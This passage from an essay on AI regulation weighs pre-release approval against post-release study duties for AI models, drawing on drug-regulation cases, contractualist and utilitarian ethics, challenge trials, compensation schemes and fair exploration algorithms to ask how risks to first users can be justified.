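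A regulator with more staff would depend less on the companies. Carpenter counts more than 60,000 bank examiners in the United States. The EU's AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

Opponents of requiring approval before release argue that it would delay useful products. If a review took six months, the public would always be using models at least six months old, and a developer might have to wait for permission to fix a known fault. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure because it leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that regulation should start with compulsory transparency.

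Approval could also protect large companies from competition. Tests costing $20 million would take 4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million but only 0.1% from one that earns $20 billion. A start-up might never launch. California and New York avoid part of this problem by exempting smaller companies from many duties, though a small company could still release a dangerous model.

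These are good reasons not to require approval for every new model. They are weaker reasons to reject a confirmatory duty, which lets the developer release the model and study it afterwards. The cost would still burden smaller companies, but a regulator could limit the duty to products with many users or serious risks. The case for requiring approval is strongest for a model that could cause irreversible harm on its first day, because a study after release would come too late.

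### Enforcing a duty on a short-lived product

Drug regulators struggle to withdraw a product, and Makena stayed on sale throughout its dispute. An AI developer can replace a model on its own servers within a day, and users can usually go back to the previous version. A mistaken suspension would therefore do less harm than taking away a patient's only drug, so a regulator could reasonably suspend a suspect model while it and the developer argue. Suspension would not work for models that people have already downloaded, and it would be costly for businesses that rely on the new version's features.

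A developer may replace a model before a study of it ends. A developer that expected bad results could end its follow-up duty by launching a successor, much as Biogen ended its trial of Aduhelm when it discontinued the drug.

A regulator could prevent this by attaching the duty to the product instead of to one version of the model. In a year-long study of emotional dependence, for example, researchers could randomly offer some volunteers a companion chatbot and others an alternative, while the developer updated the chatbot as usual. The results would show how people fared with the product as the company ran it, but not which version caused any effect. A developer that withdrew its chatbot would still have to publish what it had learned, as Japan requires for regenerative medicines.

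Frequent releases could also give a regulator more leverage. Carpenter points out that a drug company has reason to behave well because it will need the FDA's approval for its next drug. That has not been enough to get follow-up studies done. He cites research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments five years later. But an AI developer may want to launch its next model within months, so a regulator that could delay the launch until an overdue study was finished would give it a strong reason to finish the study quickly. The American laws give regulators no such power. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market, but the Act does not require this kind of follow-up study.

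## Fairness between earlier and later users

A follow-up study can ensure that people learn from a risky release, but it does not help those the product has already harmed. In Gans's economic example, first users of a new AI each expect to lose 0.2. Later users each expect to gain 0.7, because by then the developer will know whether the AI is harmful. Someone with an equal chance of being in either group expects to gain 0.25, the average of the two figures, and so has reason to want the release. But a person who knows she is a first user would need a reason other than self-interest to accept the release.

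### Adding up gains and losses

One possible reason is that the release does more good than harm. Each pair of one first user and one later user gains 0.5 overall, and a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, does not object to how that gain is distributed between them.

Alex John London, in *For the Common Good* (2022), objects that this reasoning lets researchers impose large risks on a few participants whenever enough future patients benefit. If later users outnumbered first users by a thousand to one, the same calculation would justify an expected loss of almost 700 for each first user. London also doubts that anyone can weigh one person's loss against another's gain precisely enough, because people with different life plans value the same state of health differently (a stiff finger matters more to a violinist than to most people, for example).

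MacKay, in *Review of For the Common Good*, finds much of this persuasive but doubts that research ethics can entirely avoid adding up benefits and harms across people. Health economists already compare outcomes using quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Governments need a measure like this to decide which research to fund. This answers the measurement problem well, but it gives the first users no reason to accept their loss.

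### What each person could accept

Contractualists try to justify an action to each person separately. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right only if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so no number of headaches outweighs one death. A person also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

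Contractualists disagree about when to weigh these burdens. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

Frick judges burdens ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, and chooses the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. If a healthy life is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Ex post contractualists judge burdens by how things will turn out. They choose the first vaccine because about a thousand children would die under the second, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon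 took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

On the ex ante view, the developer may release the AI even if the first users know who they are, because a first user's complaint against the release (0.2) is weaker than a later user's complaint against withholding it (0.7). But this comparison leaves out how many people are on each side, so it would also permit a release in which a thousand first users each lost 0.2 for the sake of one later user. Frick accepts that contractualism sometimes has to be supplemented with principles that count overall well-being.

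The ex post verdict depends on how the harm is spread. In Gans's example, there is a 30% chance that every first user of the AI loses 3 and a 70% chance that every first user gains 1. Suppose instead that exactly 30% of first users will lose 3 and the rest will gain 1, and that their experience shows later users whether to avoid the AI. The average is still −0.2 for first users and 0.7 for later users. But now some first users are certain to lose 3, while no later user can gain more than 1, so the losers could reject the release. In Gans's version there will probably be no victims, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that philosophers disagree about how to discount a harm that may never happen.

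Critics say the ex post view forbids too much. It would rule out air travel, for instance, because debris from a plane will eventually hit someone who never flies. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles turn out to be forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out almost everything people do, since nearly all of it puts someone at risk.

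Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who will either kill one of 26 hostages or slightly disfigure the other 25, and makes you choose. If you know that the one hostage is Zeta, contractualists tell you to save her. If you don't know who it is, letting the villain kill gives each hostage slightly better prospects (9.62 rather than 9.52 on a scale of 0 to 10), so on the ex ante view you should let one of them die.

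A developer that relied on this view would have a reason not to find out whom its product harms. Frick has a partial reply, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would be unreasonably burdensome. If a developer could easily check whether most of the harm fell on teenagers, it could not defend the release by citing the average user's prospects.

### Taking turns

The first users of one product are usually later users of many others. Someone who has gained 0.7 as a later user and then loses 0.2 as a first user has still gained 0.5 overall. Faden and colleagues rely on this kind of exchange when they argue for a duty to contribute to medical learning.

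The reciprocity argument works only if people take turns. A person who always waits for the second version gains 0.7 each time, while one who always buys the first version loses 0.2 each time. MacKay raises a similar problem for London, who thinks a just society must carry out research but wants participation to be voluntary. If too few people volunteer, the government could pay people to take part, but perhaps only poorer people would respond, and everyone else would benefit without taking part. MacKay suggests that compulsory participation might be fairer, enforced, for example, by denying Medicare to people who refuse to join studies.

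Few people would accept that for a commercial product. Reciprocity more plausibly supports small duties, such as reporting a fault so the developer can fix it for others.

### Limits on risk in research

London's own approach starts from equal concern for participants and future patients. He defines the common good as the basic interests everyone shares, such as the health, freedom and abilities to pursue a plan of life. He argues that researchers may not sacrifice one person's basic interests to promote other people's. They may assign someone to a treatment only if experts are uncertain or disagree about whether another option would better protect her basic interests, a condition similar to Freedman's clinical equipoise. Every participant then gets care that at least "a reasonable minority of expert clinicians" would recommend.

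An average expected loss of 0.2 can pass this test if the experts disagree about the risk. If they all put the chance that the AI is harmful at 30%, they all expect first users to lose, and the test forbids the study. If half put it at 20% and half at 40%, the 20% group expects first users to gain 0.2 and the 40% group expects them to lose 0.6. The average is still a loss of 0.2, but the test now permits a study.

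MacKay thinks the test is too lax when a policy has several effects. In Zambia, researchers compared poor households that received cash grants of about $12 a month with households that would receive them later. Earlier evidence had shown that such grants improved food security and school enrolment, but their effects on children's health and other outcomes were uncertain. London's test would therefore have allowed the researchers to withhold the grants even if there had been enough money for everyone. MacKay defends the study by arguing that a lottery was fair because there wasn't enough.

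An AI model could pass London's test for a similarly bad reason if it were clearly less honest than its predecessor but experts were unsure whether it was worse overall. A developer using the test would have to decide beforehand which interests matter most.

Research ethicists have not agreed on a ceiling for the risk that healthy volunteers may take. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* mentions proposals to set it at a 1% risk of death, or at the risk that living organ donors take. Others would set no ceiling if competent adults consent and the research is valuable enough.

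### Volunteers who agree to be infected

Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people, are medicine's closest parallel to asking first users to accept a loss. Sherman, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *The Future of Flu*, point out that volunteers get no health benefit, so only the benefit to society can justify the risk. They would allow such trials only when no other method can answer the question.

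In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers would give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo, expose them to the virus and isolate them until they could no longer infect anyone. A separate study would check short-term safety in at least 3,000 vaccinated people. Eyal and colleagues thought this approach could make a vaccine available several months sooner.

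Eyal and colleagues compared the volunteers to firefighters and living organ donors, who also risk their health for others. Besides consent and social benefit, their argument relied on safeguards. Volunteers would have to pass several tests of whether they understood the risks. They would come from places where they were likely to catch the virus anyway, and would have guaranteed access to the best available care. The researchers expected the net risk to be low or even negative.

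One worry about SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials was that they would attract reckless people or people who needed the money. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*, a survey of people who had expressed interest, found consistently altruistic motives and no special sign of poor risk perception or economic vulnerability. This is good evidence that some people will knowingly accept a risk for strangers, though expressing interest is easier than taking part.

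Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, warned that the social value of challenge trials depends on some expectation that vaccines will reach people sooner. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in London in March 2021, according to Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. By then several countries were already using vaccines that had passed conventional trials. Scientists could still learn about the infection from the study, but it began too late to speed up the first vaccines, which had been the main argument for challenge trials a year earlier.

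An AI developer could run a study of emotional dependence in much the same way, by testing whether volunteers understood the risk, monitoring them and paying for any care they needed.

### Compensating the people who lose

If the two groups are the same size, and each later user paid a different first user more than 0.2 but less than 0.7, both groups would be better off in expectation. With a payment of 0.45, everyone would expect to gain 0.25.

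The timing of compensation matters. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and has a one in a million chance of being badly hurt by falling debris. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, society could pay that sum to each person the debris injures, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance. Both offers have the same expected value, so Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why Jeb, having lost an arm, is owed more than his 50 cents. He calls this callous. If people at risk would rather be compensated after an injury, a slightly larger advance payment would change their preference, and Jeb would still be left with almost nothing.

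Under the ex post view, full compensation also allows air travel to continue, because the injured person no longer has a decisive complaint. But no payment can fully compensate someone who has died.

In Gans's example, the developer withdraws the AI if it proves harmful, so there are no later users whose gains could compensate the first users. The money has to come from other products. Suppose there are ten products, each with one first user and one potential later user, and three prove harmful. The first users of the harmful products lose 9 in total, more than the 7 that later users gain from the safe products. The first users of the safe products also gain 7, so a levy of about 64% on everyone's gains would fund full compensation. With ten later users for every first user, the levy would fall to about 12%.

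The US uses a small tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people whom vaccines injure. Karas's *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* proposes a similar fund for patients who took a drug under accelerated approval for a use that was later withdrawn. All of them could recover what they had paid for the drug. Those it had injured could also claim for medical costs, lost wages and suffering, without having to prove that the drug was to blame if the injury was on an official list. The money would come from the fees that drug companies pay the FDA and from a tax on the withdrawn drug's revenue. In return, companies could not be sued over risks disclosed on the label.

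Karas answers the objection that these patients accepted the risk by arguing that most of them could not see it, which fits the evidence that few doctors and websites explain accelerated approval. The tax is a more serious weakness. Karas hopes it will make companies more careful about seeking early approval, but it could also give them another reason to fight a withdrawal, as Makena's owner did. The fund would also pay nothing to a patient injured by a drug that later won full approval, even though later patients benefit from what doctors learned from her injury.

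Karas writes that harm to patients who took drugs that were later withdrawn almost certainly goes uncompensated at present. No AI developer appears to run a compensation fund, so injured users have to sue. Governments have sometimes compensated people who bore risks for everyone else, but they have been slow to do it. The US has approved more than 42,000 claims from people who became ill after uranium mining or nuclear tests, under a law passed in 1990, decades after much of the exposure.

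### When an algorithm chooses who goes first

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called exploration. An algorithm that recommends drug doses can choose the dose that looks best so far, or it can try an uncertain one and learn from the result. If the uncertain dose turns out to be worse, the patient who received it has had worse treatment for the benefit of later patients.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, examine how this burden falls on different groups. As a simplified example, suppose doctors need to try a new drug 100 times to be sure that it is worse than the existing treatments. A patient in group A who tries the drug loses one unit of health, while a patient in group B loses two because group B's existing treatment is better.

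| Who tries the drug | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group separately, 100 times each | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Only group A, 100 times | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both groups, 50 times each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The total loss is smallest when group A does all the exploring. But group A then loses as much as it would have on its own, while group B learns without exploring. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every algorithm that minimises the total loss leaves at least one group with no gain from sharing information.

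Baek and Farias base their solution on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The algorithm calculates how much each group reduces its loss compared with learning alone, multiplies these reductions together and chooses the division of trials with the largest product. In the example, that is 50 trials each, which halves both groups' losses. They tested the method on real data about warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. It balanced the reductions across races and age groups with only a small increase in the total loss.

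Companies could use this method to choose who gets an experimental model, provided that they measure the right loss. A company that counted only lost revenue would explore mostly on people who use its free version. Exploration can also happen by accident, when a product reaches people whom the tests left out. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices authorised by the FDA, 93 of which had not been evaluated at more than one site. When those devices were used elsewhere, some patients may have been unlike anyone they had been tested on.

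### Who gets the later benefit

Many first users will also be later users. Someone who is certain to use both versions expects to gain 0.5 overall, and someone with about a 29% chance of using the second expects to break even. Most chatbot users can expect to be around when the next model arrives in a few months, but a patient with advanced cancer may well die before a confirmatory trial ends. Even among chatbot users, those whom the first version hurts most are the least likely to benefit from the second, since they may be dead or too badly harmed. And a first user who could have waited while others tested the product has still given up 0.2 for other people's sake.

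First users have a stronger complaint if they could not easily refuse. A volunteer can turn down a challenge trial, but an employee may have to use whatever AI agent her company buys. A person who cannot afford a therapist may gain more from a free chatbot than a richer user would, so her net risk may be lower, but she is also less able to turn it down. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. By this principle, a developer that could cheaply have made the chatbot safer cannot excuse itself by saying that the user had nothing better.

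The benefit to later users may also never arrive. London notes that serious harm to early participants can discourage a whole field, citing Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial. Or the company may keep most of the benefit. Suppose it raises the price of the improved AI so that later users expect to gain only 0.1 each and the company takes the other 0.6. The total is unchanged, so a utilitarian who counts a unit of profit like any other gain would still approve. But a later user now has less at stake than a first user, so she can no longer say that withholding the AI would burden her more. The company could pay each first user 0.2 and still expect to keep 0.4.
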